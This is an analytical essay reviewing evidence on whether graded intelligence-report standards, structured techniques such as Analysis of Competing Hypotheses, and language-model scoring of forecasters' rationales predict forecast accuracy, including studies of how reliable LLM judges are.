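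Josh Kerbel worries that the standards discourage creative thinking in analysts. He argues that analysts now have more information than they can use, and study systems whose connections matter as much as their parts. Creativity, by one definition, means breaking rules, so a service that trains its analysts to follow a list may get fewer original ideas. This is plausible, but Riehle cites no evidence that analysts have become less creative since 2007. The standard on alternatives also gives analysts some credit for considering possibilities that others have missed, though an original idea earns nothing extra if it turns out to be the main conclusion.

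Defenders of the standards mostly accept that meeting them doesn't guarantee excellent work. Bishop calls them necessary but not sufficient, and says they exist to guide analysts and develop their skills as well as to grade reports. The DIA uses them this way, giving analysts a list of qualities a report should have and encouraging them to consult it from the first draft. The list ranks a clear main message and sound logic as critical, above correct spelling. Marcoci and colleagues add that critics expect too much of the reforms, since even Richard Betts, who argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, thought small improvements were possible.

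This defence works better for an agency than for the ministry. An agency that wants to know whether its analysts need more training in describing sources can average grades over hundreds of reports, and most of the random disagreement will cancel out. The ministry has one memo, so it can't average across reports. Two students who had practised with the scale still typically differed by about four points out of 24, so if one official gives a memo 15 and another gives a rival memo 18, the ministry has little reason to prefer the second.

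## Whether well-graded intelligence reports are more accurate

A dependable grade would help the ministry only if better-graded reports also contain better forecasts. Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide tested this in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* and found that higher-graded reports by Dutch trainee analysts tended to be more accurate. But several features of their study could have produced that result even if good analysis did not improve accuracy. In experiments on a method that agencies teach to make analysis more rigorous, people who used the method judged no more accurately than people who didn't.

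### Grades and accuracy in a Dutch training course

The reports came from a four-week course that is mandatory for intelligence analysts in the Dutch armed forces. Trainees learn a standard process of analysis, practise it in groups of three or four and then repeat it alone. They write reports of about 3,000 words on real security questions, using only public sources. Manger and van der Weide recovered 248 archived reports dating from 2018 to early 2024 but could use only 105. They dropped 92 that described a situation without forecasting anything, 30 whose forecasts had not yet come due, and 13 for which the written report was missing. They also dropped six that gave no probability and two whose forecasts applied only if something else happened first.

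Two graders scored the reports from 0 to 3 on each of seven of the nine tradecraft standards, for a maximum of 21. They left out visuals and consistency with earlier reports, which did not apply. They also changed the accuracy standard to cover only how well a report described the key factors that would point to the event, because the study measured correctness separately.

The graders practised on 15 reports and refined their instructions. They agreed well on ten more, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .84, but ten is a small sample, and two people who have worked out their instructions together may make the same mistakes. The graders then divided up the remaining reports, so most reports had only one grader. The average total was 8.2. Reports scored lowest on sourcing, where almost all got 0 or 1. Many misdescribed their sources or cited material that the graders could not trace.

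To score accuracy, Manger and van der Weide replaced each verbal probability with the midpoint of the range that the Dutch forces assign to it. "Likely", for example, means 60% to 90%, so it became 75%. Two researchers separately searched a news archive to check whether each event had happened. They disagreed on five events and put this down to data-entry mistakes.

Reports with higher grades tended to have better (lower) Brier scores, with a rank correlation of −.36. The better-graded of two reports would be more accurate about 62% of the time by Dunlap's formula, which fits single forecasts only loosely.

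Manger and van der Weide also compared forecasts that pointed the right way (successes) with those that pointed the wrong way (failures), leaving out forecasts of 50%. Their group sizes imply 63 successes, 17 failures and 25 reports at 50%. Successes had higher grades, with a rank-biserial correlation of −.50, so a randomly chosen success would have a higher grade than a randomly chosen failure about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

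If the grades in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, about 90% of the forecasts in the better-graded half of these 80 would be successes, compared with about two-thirds in the other half. A ministry would find that difference useful but would still have to expect exceptions, because about a quarter of the successful reports had poor grades.

Grades for uncertainty, logic and the revised accuracy standard were significantly related to the Brier score, but grades for sourcing, separating evidence from assumptions, alternatives and relevance were not. With 105 reports, a correlation weaker than about .19 would not reach significance, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. The sourcing grades also varied too little to show much. The grades for alternatives ranged from 0 to 3, so the lack of a significant relationship there is more informative. In the vaccine example,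 rewriting the memo raised its score from 6 to 12, and all six points came from sourcing, assumptions and alternatives. If the Dutch results carried over, the ministry would have no reason to think those improvements made the 15% estimate more accurate.

### What else could explain the result

A correlation of −.36 is surprisingly strong for single forecasts. In the earlier example, a grader who could always tell the 10% forecaster from the 30% forecaster achieved only about .10. The trainees may have differed from each other more than those two forecasters did, but the reports at 50-50 are a simpler explanation. The best and worst Brier scores that Manger and van der Weide report imply that trainees never used the two most extreme expressions, "confirmed" and "remote", so every report received one of five scores.

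| Forecast | Reports | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed the right way | 63 | 0.006 or 0.063 |
| 50-50 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Pointed the wrong way | 17 | 0.563 or 0.856 |

Most trainees who favored one outcome were right, so avoiding a 50-50 forecast was usually enough to get a better Brier score. If a grader ignored the analysis and gave one point to any forecast other than 50-50, the grades would have a rank correlation with the Brier score of between −.42 and −.49, given these group sizes. That is stronger than the −.36 for the real grades. The real correlation could therefore come largely from graders marking down reports that gave 50-50 forecasts.

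The real graders gave the 50-50 reports lower grades than the successes. Manger and van der Weide report an effect of −.32, but the test statistic they print beside it works out at about −.24, which would not be statistically significant. They suspect that "even chance" often reflected weak work instead of real uncertainty, since only 28% of the events given those odds happened. An overseer who gets an answer of 50% from an AI system might reasonably ask how the system reached it.

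The comparison of successes with failures is better evidence because it leaves out the 50-50 reports. But it depends on only 17 failures, and the 75% could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

Differences between years could also have inflated both results. The class of 2021 had an average grade of 6.7, and 45% of its committed forecasts failed, about twice the rate for the whole sample. Manger and van der Weide attribute the failures to an unusually unpredictable year and note that the team of instructors had changed. If new instructors led to lower grades while world events caused the failures, grades and accuracy would be correlated across the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each class. Manger and van der Weide do not report correlations for each year separately.

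Hindsight is a more serious concern. The graders scored the reports before anyone searched the news archive, but the events had already happened, and Manger and van der Weide describe no steps to keep the graders from knowing the outcomes. If a report from early 2021 argued that the Afghan government would survive, the argument is likely to look weaker to a grader who knows that the Taliban took Kabul that August. The revised accuracy standard, one of the three associated with the Brier score, seems especially vulnerable because a grader who knows the outcome also knows which factors turned out to matter.

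Researchers can prevent this kind of problem. When Lehner and colleagues asked experts whether events had happened, they withheld the forecasts so that these could not influence the experts' answers. People who grade reports need to be kept from knowing the outcomes. The simplest way is to grade reports before their forecasts come due, as Manger and van der Weide could have done with the 30 reports they had to drop.

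Even an accurately measured correlation would not show that rigour improves forecasts. Able trainees may both write clearer reports and forecast better. Most of the events did not happen, and trainees were far better at predicting that something would not happen (about 0.06 wrong forecasts for every right one) than that it would (about 0.44). If cautious trainees predicted more often that events would not happen and also wrote more careful reports, grades would correlate with accuracy even if rigour had no effect. The difficulty of the question is a less likely explanation, because harder questions led to less accurate forecasts but not to lower grades.

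Some features of the study probably hid part of any real relationship between grades and accuracy. A trainee who meant 62% and another who meant 88% got the same score if both wrote "likely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 geopolitical forecasts, that rounding numbers to match common verbal expressions makes forecasts less accurate. One person graded most of the reports, which added more noise. Manger and van der Weide also wonder whether an American scale suits Dutch reports.

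It is hard to say how these influences balance out. The study is some evidence that better-graded reports are more accurate, but the ministry should not treat −.36 as an estimate of how well grades predict accuracy for experienced analysts' forecasts, let alone for those of AI systems.

### Does following a rigorous method help?

To find out whether rigour causes accuracy, researchers have to change how people work and see whether their judgments improve. They have done this with structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to protect analysts from common reasoning errors. The Dutch trainees learned several of them. The most studied technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA.

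An analyst using ACH draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the pieces of evidence down the side. In each cell, the analyst rates how consistent the evidence is with the explanation, from −2 to 2, and then adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. Heuer meant the method to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

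Because ACH ignores positive ratings, it can rank a well-supported explanation below one with almost no support. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. A rival explanation has almost no support, but only one piece of evidence counts mildly against it, so it scores −1 and ranks higher.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were randomly assigned to receive ACH training and use the method, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst judged which of four invented tribes a detainee belonged to, given the size of each tribe, how common 12 characteristics were in each, and which of these the detainee had. The correct probabilities could be calculated with Bayes'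 theorem, assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

The analysts who used ACH missed the correct probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, and the others missed by 21. Random answers would have missed by 33. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out a benefit from ACH of more than about two points on this task. ACH didn't make the judgments more coherent either. The detainee had to belong to one of the four tribes, so the four probabilities should have added to 100%. They averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it, although this difference could also be due to chance.

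ACH did make analysts much better at telling which characteristics were useful for identifying the tribe. Their ratings of usefulness correlated at .68 with a mathematical measure of it, compared with .17 for analysts who didn't use ACH. A grader who looked at how the analysts assessed the evidence would have preferred the ACH group, although its final probabilities were no better. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the crude rule for adding up the ratings wasted what the analysts had learned.

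A simple correction afterwards improved accuracy more than the method did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error across all 50 analysts fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 reduced it to 9. Part of this second gain came from averaging itself, which pulled every estimate towards 25% and reduced the error even for random answers. But averaging put the tribes in a more accurate order only when the answers came from the real analysts.

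Supporters of ACH could object that real intelligence problems rarely come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should work on a harder one. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because a method for organising untidy evidence might be most useful on those harder problems.

A later experiment, reported in Karvetski and Mandel (2020), *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, came closer to real conditions. It asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence included vague words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. There were no correct answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with each other and with that person's own reading of the evidence. People who used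 analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were no more consistent than those who didn't. They also tended to count evidence in favour of one explanation when it supported both equally.

Karvetski and Mandel describe other experiments with similar results. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In another experiment, people's probabilities were less coherent after they used ACH than before, and no more accurate than those of a control group. ACH users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, in effect counting the same evidence twice.

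The need for ACH may be smaller than Heuer thought. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias on their tasks. In a separate experiment with 161 university students and staff, laying out the evidence in an ACH table did not reduce the bias, but putting the explanations down the side and the evidence across the top did.

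These experiments are also limited because people don't always follow the method they are assigned. Dhami and colleagues report that most of the British analysts in the ACH group used supporting evidence despite the instructions, and that 80% of the control group drew up a similar table without being told to. The two groups therefore worked more alike than intended. In a Dutch experiment with 191 law students, only about a third of those trained in ACH said they had used its table. Another limit is that Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami took part in many of the studies, so more tests by other researchers would be valuable.

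A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart called the evidence for ACH highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion because the earlier studies were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy.

ICD 203 doesn't require analysts to use ACH, and a report can assess alternatives well without it. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about sourcing or clear writing. But they are consistent with the Dutch finding that grades for assessing alternatives were unrelated to accuracy. An analyst can list the alternatives and compare each with the evidence, as a grader would want, and still combine the evidence badly.

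### Scoring the forecasts themselves

An agency that records its forecasts as numbers can measure their accuracy instead of inferring it from grades. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* for a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts wrote reports in words, but the internal versions also gave a number for each forecast. As Mandel explains in Policy Options, "very unlikely" stood for 10% and "almost certain" for 90%. The numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean and later made it possible to score six years of forecasts.

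The final sample contained 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts. Two experts from outside the unit judged what had happened, and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked. In 94% of all forecasts, the probability was on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.24. On the Dutch questions, the same strategy would have scored about 0.19, hardly worse than the trainees' 0.185.

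The Canadian analysts had the advantages of specialist knowledge, secret sources, and managers and colleagues who reviewed their drafts. Some of their questions were probably easy, such as whether either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts sorted the forecasts by difficulty, and the analysts did well on the harder ones too. But nobody else forecast the same events, so it is impossible to say how well another group would have done.

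When the analysts' probabilities were wrong, they were usually too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing 75% with 90%, and 25% with 10%, would have brought the forecasts closer to what happened. With similar changes at other levels, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they chose these corrections using the same forecasts they tested them on, and they warn other agencies to study their own records before copying the corrections.

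The results held up under some severe assumptions. About 16% of the unit's forecasts used words such as "could" that were too vague to convert into a probability. Treating all of these as 50% forecasts raised the average Brier score only to 0.097. Allowing for forecasts with unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090.

This does not settle whether process standards improve accuracy. Alan Barnes, who ran the unit and co-wrote the study, had introduced several standards to make its analysis more rigorous, including the fixed meanings for probability words. The standards may have helped, but the study does not compare this work with the unit's earlier work or with the work of a unit that lacked the standards.

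Outcomes can also be used to check only some of what analysts write. The unit's reports contained 3,881 judgments, and fewer than 40% of them received a score. A quarter of all the judgments explained past or current events, and another 15% were forecasts that applied only under some condition. The ministry would still have to assess such judgments in some other way.

### Reports against a prediction market

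Comparing two sets of forecasts on the same questions ensures that neither set has easier questions. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports and posted them as questions on a prediction market open to analysts across several agencies. Participants used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price of a share served as the group's probability. The reports had an excellent reputation, and each represented the agreed view of leading experts from several agencies.

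The reports gave no numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. These estimates missed the outcome by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for the market. The reports seemed to give 24 events a chance of about 70%, but only eight of them happened. The market was also poorly calibrated at that level, where only four of 15 events happened.

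The market's forecasts began weeks or months after the reports appeared, so part of its lead could have come from fresher news. But the lead was smaller when the delay was longer, and it persisted when the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, raised a more serious objection. Readers had to give their own forecast for each event before estimating what the report implied, and their forecasts and estimates correlated at .52. Mandel argues that the readers' own opinions influenced their estimates, so the study did not measure the accuracy of the reports alone. A reanalysis of the data supports this concern.

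| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers were about as accurate as the market when they gave their own opinions, and did worse only when they had to work out what a report meant. Some of the reports' apparent error may therefore have come from the difficulty of interpreting them. Mandel concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out an advantage for the market.

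This ambiguity is also a fault in the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Officials who used these reports to make decisions would have faced the same ambiguity, however highly other analysts thought of the reports.

A report can still be useful when its forecast is poor. In 37 cases, readers changed their forecasts in the opposite direction from what the report implied, and 32 of those changes brought them closer to the truth. Stastny and Lehner think these readers learned from the report's account of what was driving events and drew a better conclusion than its authors did. These cases are a small part of the data, but they suggest that an official who follows the vaccine memo's argument about the early trial and the developer's money might reach a better estimate than 15%.

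Mandel proposes a fairer test in which market participants and analysts working in the usual way answer the same questions, and an agreed method converts the analysts' words to numbers. If separate graders scored the analysts' reports before any of the outcomes were known, the test would also show whether grades predict accuracy.

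## Scoring forecasters' explanations with language models

Manger and van der Weide had only 105 reports to grade. Forecasting tournaments have collected hundreds of thousands of rationales, short written explanations of forecasts that could later be checked, and a language model can grade one for less than a cent. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), in 55,463 rationales. A score that combined the markers correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at .51 with forecasters' average accuracy.

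Researchers had already used simpler programs to find some signs of skill in forecasters' writing. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the best and worst 500 forecasters in their data from a public forecasting site. The best wrote longer justifications, hedged more, quoted outside sources more often and wrote more about the past. Programs given only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, found that top forecasters more often used a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. When a 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range or longer missile, one forecaster speculated that Kim Jong Un craves attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such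 launch was in 2017, which gives a rough frequency to start from.

These programs relied mostly on the words a forecaster used. Counting uses of "however" doesn't show whether the writer has really weighed an objection. A language model can make a reasonable attempt at judging that.

### Sixty patterns

The rationales come from ACE (Aggregative Contingent Estimation), a tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for political, economic and security events and could add explanations. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. The length rule mainly removed stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times. Half of the remaining rationales had 35 words or fewer, which is far shorter than an intelligence report.

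The researchers defined each pattern and predicted whether it would go with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither. They expected higher accuracy with Statistical Reasoning, which includes working out how often similar events have happened, and lower accuracy with Simplification Bias, which means reducing a complex situation to a simple one. They made no prediction for Causal Reasoning, because people find causal stories easy to produce whether or not the stories are right. GPT-4o later found causal reasoning in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%.

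For each rationale, GPT-4o received the question, the rules for resolving it, the forecast and its date, and all sixty definitions. It scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, and 2 if the pattern was clearly present. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

One published example concerns the six-party talks with North Korea. On 20 December 2013 a forecaster gave a 2% chance that the talks would resume before 1 January. The rationale pointed out that time was running out, that the United States kept insisting on discussing nuclear weapons, and that Kim had not yet signalled any willingness to do so. The paper doesn't print GPT-4o's scores for this rationale, but under its definitions a grader might score three of the patterns like this:

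| Pattern | Predicted accuracy | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Higher | 2 | The shortage of time is the first argument |
| Inside View | Lower | 2 | The forecaster ignores how often stalled talks have resumed in the past |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | Higher | 1 | Both point to "no", but the wording is less certain than 2% |

### From sixty scores to one

To combine the patterns, Karvetski and colleagues used a form of regression called LASSO. Ordinary regression gives each pattern a weight and chooses the weights that predict accuracy with the smallest squared errors. When dozens of patterns overlap, some of those weights will fit accidents in the data. LASSO discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights. It minimises

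average (actual accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ × (sum of the weights' absolute values),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If a pattern improves the predictions by less than the penalty costs, its weight becomes exactly zero. The researchers had already dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Of the other fifty, LASSO kept 19 for predicting the accuracy of single forecasts.

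To avoid testing the weights on the same data used to fit them, the researchers divided the 368 questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and used them to score the rationales in the fifth. They repeated this until they had scored the rationales in all five groups.

The researchers measured a single forecast's accuracy by subtracting its Brier score from the score of a small crowd's forecast, usually the median of the previous 11 forecasts on the same question. A positive number means the forecast beat the crowd. This adjusts for difficulty, since a hard question is hard for the crowd too. To measure a forecaster's accuracy, they compared the person's Brier scores with other people's on the same questions and averaged the results over a season. They included only people with rationales on at least ten questions, which gave 1,770 seasonal records.

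For single forecasts, the patterns with the largest positive weights were Forecast and Rationale Align (0.023) and Inevitable or Impossible (0.011). Those with the largest negative weights were Extreme Confidence (−0.019) and Confirmation Bias (−0.010). Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation. If a rationale is one standard deviation above average on alignment and one below on extreme confidence, the forecast's predicted accuracy is 0.042 higher. The average forecast was about 0.045 worse than the crowd, so that increase would bring it almost level with the crowd.

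But individual weights are hard to interpret. "Extreme Confidence" and "Inevitable or Impossible" both detect language of near-certainty, yet their weights have opposite signs. LASSO also often keeps only one of several overlapping patterns, so a pattern with a weight of zero may still be useful.

With that caution, the patterns closest to the tradecraft standards contributed little. Forecasters so rarely assessed the credibility of their sources that the researchers dropped the pattern. Describing several possible futures and naming the developments that would change the forecast both got a weight of zero. The revisions that doubled the vaccine memo's grade under ICD 203 would therefore have raised its EQM score only indirectly, perhaps by making the memo look less one-sided.

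### How the score compares with other indicators

Karvetski and colleagues compared the EQM score with a score built the same way from 122 older measures, including word lists and the earlier detector of comparison classes. The score based on older measures had a correlation with accuracy of .06 for single forecasts and .39 for forecasters, while the EQM score had correlations of .19 and .51. By Dunlap's formula, the forecast with the higher EQM score would be more accurate than the other in a pair about 56% of the time, and the forecaster with the higher score would be more accurate about 67% of the time.

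Most of the predictions about individual patterns were also right. Of the 23 patterns clearly linked statistically to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 were linked in the predicted direction, as were 34 of the 36 clearly linked to the accuracy of forecasters. Unexpectedly, people who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast were slightly more accurate than average.

A second study compared EQMs with other information an overseer might have. The researchers fitted the weights on one season of the tournament and tested them on the next.

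| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with forecasters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Making small updates | .13 | .57 |
| EQM score | .16 | .55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Older text measures | .05 | .43 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

Past accuracy was clearly the best guide to how well a forecaster would do, but it takes months of resolved questions to establish. Updating habits can be seen only when people forecast the same question repeatedly. A rationale is available immediately, and for single forecasts the EQM score was slightly better than any other measure in the table, though .16 is still low.

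In this study, the researchers multiplied each forecaster's accuracy by the share of questions that person had answered, so someone who forecast rarely would score near zero. Active forecasters tend to stay active, which probably raised the .70. The model behind the .55 used the number of questions answered as well as the patterns, so that figure doesn't come entirely from the writing.

### Human readers and the appeal of length

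An overseer could also read the rationales. In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform read some of them as tips and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist from the project's forecasting training. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. The average rating correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at .07, compared with .23 for EQMs. Across the 141 forecasters with enough rated rationales, the correlations with forecasters' accuracy were .40 for ratings and .50 for EQMs, a difference that could be due to chance.

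Raters strongly preferred long rationales. The square root of the word count correlated at .62 with their ratings but at −.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Raters also liked factual rationales, which tended to accompany more accurate forecasts, but they gave facts more weight than this link justified. They hardly penalised extreme confidence, even though it had the largest weight of any pattern in a regression predicting accuracy.

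Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, had found much the same with tips from a similar pair of platforms. Readers could revise their forecasts after seeing a tip, so the researchers could check whether the revision helped. A tip's rating correlated at .45 with how often readers changed their forecasts, but at .01 with whether the changes improved accuracy. A tip's length predicted its rating well (.59) but hardly predicted whether it made readers' forecasts more accurate (.02).

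The raters in the ACE study also disagreed with each other. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories, above 3 or not, pairs of raters agreed 68.6% of the time. That sounds respectable, but people who use one category more than the other will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

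The raters' kappa averaged .12, which implies that they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, with a kappa of .56. But the models had an easier task, because they looked for defined patterns while the raters had to give an overall verdict.

Disagreement among raters does little to explain why their ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. Two raters' scores correlated at .33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 11 ratings would have a reliability of about .84, and the remaining noise should lower a correlation by less than a tenth. The average rating was therefore fairly stable but almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts.

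The comparison was not quite fair to the raters, though, because they saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. Raters could not notice when someone argued that an event was unlikely and then gave it a 70% probability, and this kind of mismatch strongly affects the EQM score.

### A test on questions from 2025

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it could have included the outcomes of the ACE questions. The model might therefore have rated rationales that argued for the wrong outcome as showing more confirmation bias, much as hindsight might have influenced the Dutch graders.

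Text scores may also partly detect which answer a forecaster favoured. Zong and colleagues found that phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were typical of good forecasters. In the study by Schwartz and colleagues, the tips that helped readers often contained "no" and "unlikely". Among the older measures that Karvetski and colleagues tested, the use of negative words was the best single predictor of a forecast's accuracy, although the correlation was only .03. If most events in a tournament don't happen, a scorer can do fairly well by rewarding people who lean towards "no", without judging their reasoning. Measuring accuracy against the crowd reduces this problem but may not remove it.

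The fourth study largely deals with both concerns. It used rationales from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment whose 24 questions resolved in the summer of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. Instead of answering yes or no, participants estimated quantities, giving a middle value and a range around it. Karvetski and colleagues adapted five definitions to this format but kept the weights from ACE. The EQM score correlated with accuracy at .16 across 42,809 single forecasts and .46 across 2,221 forecasters, only slightly below the original .19 and .51. Neither memorised outcomes nor a preference for "no" can therefore explain most of the correlation.

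Human readers did much better this time. Their ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at .19, compared with .16 for the EQM score. That gap is small for a study with only 24 questions, however many people answered each one, so neither method has a dependable lead for single forecasts. For the accuracy of forecasters, the readers' correlation was .33, still below that of the EQM score. These readers had rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, which may be a better question than whether it followed a checklist. Their ratings still correlated most strongly with length, at .53.

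### Why low scores are more useful than high ones

A correlation doesn't show where along the scale a score is useful, so Karvetski and colleagues sorted the 55,463 forecasts by EQM score into nine equal groups. Forecasts in the lowest group had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the crowd's on average, and those in the third-lowest were 0.04 worse. Above that, accuracy barely changed. For forecasters, average accuracy rose from −0.19 in the lowest ninth to 0.05 in the third-lowest, then rose more slowly.

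The table shows how much accuracy rises from the lowest to the highest ninth within each third of the scores. The units differ between studies, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Scores | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single forecasts** | | | |
| EQMs, all ACE rationales | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| EQMs, ACE rationales with ratings | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
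| Human ratings, ACE | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 |
| EQMs, 2025 questions | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Human ratings, 2025 questions | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Forecasters** | | | |
| EQMs, all ACE rationales | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| EQMs, ACE rationales with ratings | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Human ratings, ACE | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| EQMs, 2025 questions | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Human ratings, 2025 questions | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

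The bottom third has the largest gain in every row, though the margin is small in the last row. The gains for the 141 rated ACE forecasters are the least certain, and only one of the six, 0.47, is statistically significant.

The average ACE forecast was about 0.045 worse than the crowd, so the figures for the lowest ninths imply that the upper six ninths averaged only 0.02 or 0.03 worse. A good EQM score therefore suggests that a forecast is about as good as the median of a few other people's forecasts, but gives little sign that it is better.

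Part of the asymmetry comes from the arithmetic of Brier scores. If the crowd gives an event a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, a perfect forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.04, while a forecast of 90% loses to it by 0.77. Bad forecasts can lose to the crowd by much more than good ones can beat it, so a score that detects overconfidence will show most of its effect among the worst forecasts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry remained when the 2025 study ranked forecasts from worst to best, which removes extreme values.

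Another likely reason is that competent rationales resemble each other. Two forecasters may both cite facts, mention the deadline and state a probability that fits their argument, even if one has the facts wrong. GPT-4o looked for verifiable facts in a rationale but was not instructed to verify them. A vaccine memo that overlooked the virus's fast mutation could still score well on most of the patterns.

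The asymmetry also limits how much the score can improve a crowd forecast. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and combined only the ten or twenty that ranked best on various indicators. Choosing individual forecasts by EQM score helped little, especially when the researchers used the median. Low-scoring forecasts are often extreme, and a median already gives extreme forecasts little influence. Choosing forecasters by past accuracy or average EQM score worked better. However, the average EQM score drew on rationales from the whole season, including some written after the forecasts in question, so anyone choosing forecasters early in a season would have fewer rationales to use.

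A ministry with several forecasts could reasonably set aside one with a very low score, or ask its author for a better argument. But it would have little reason to prefer a forecast in the top ninth to one in the middle.

### Agreement between language models

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar overall results. With Gemini's scores, the correlations were .15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters, and averaging the two models' scores gave .19 and .55. A second model therefore added almost nothing for single forecasts. The two models' scores for a few patterns hardly agreed.

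The scores also depend on the list of patterns. Shuffling the order of the patterns left about 90% of GPT-4o's scores unchanged, but asking about each pattern separately left only 60% unchanged. When asked only whether the forecast and rationale were misaligned, GPT-4o gave 497 of 500 rationales the top score of 2. Without the other definitions for contrast, GPT-4o seems unable to identify what a pattern excludes. Anyone who shortens the list would have to check the scores against outcomes again.

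Agreement between LLM judges, the language models that people use as graders, is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges and found an average correlation of .21 between their errors. When n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

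n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ten judges and ρ = .21, that is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. The errors of the most accurate judges were even more closely related, including those of models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the loss higher still, as its title indicates.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a language model judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. This inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem in rubric grading, where automated judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The judges also tended not to award the top levels.

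A judge can be consistent and still be biased, for example by always picking the first answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Two of the judges repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but clearly favoured an answer because of its position. The paper also shows that raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. On one benchmark, the best judge matched human verdicts 85% of the time, but its kappa was only .51. The models did better than the ACE raters in one respect, because answer length had almost no effect on any of the models' verdicts.

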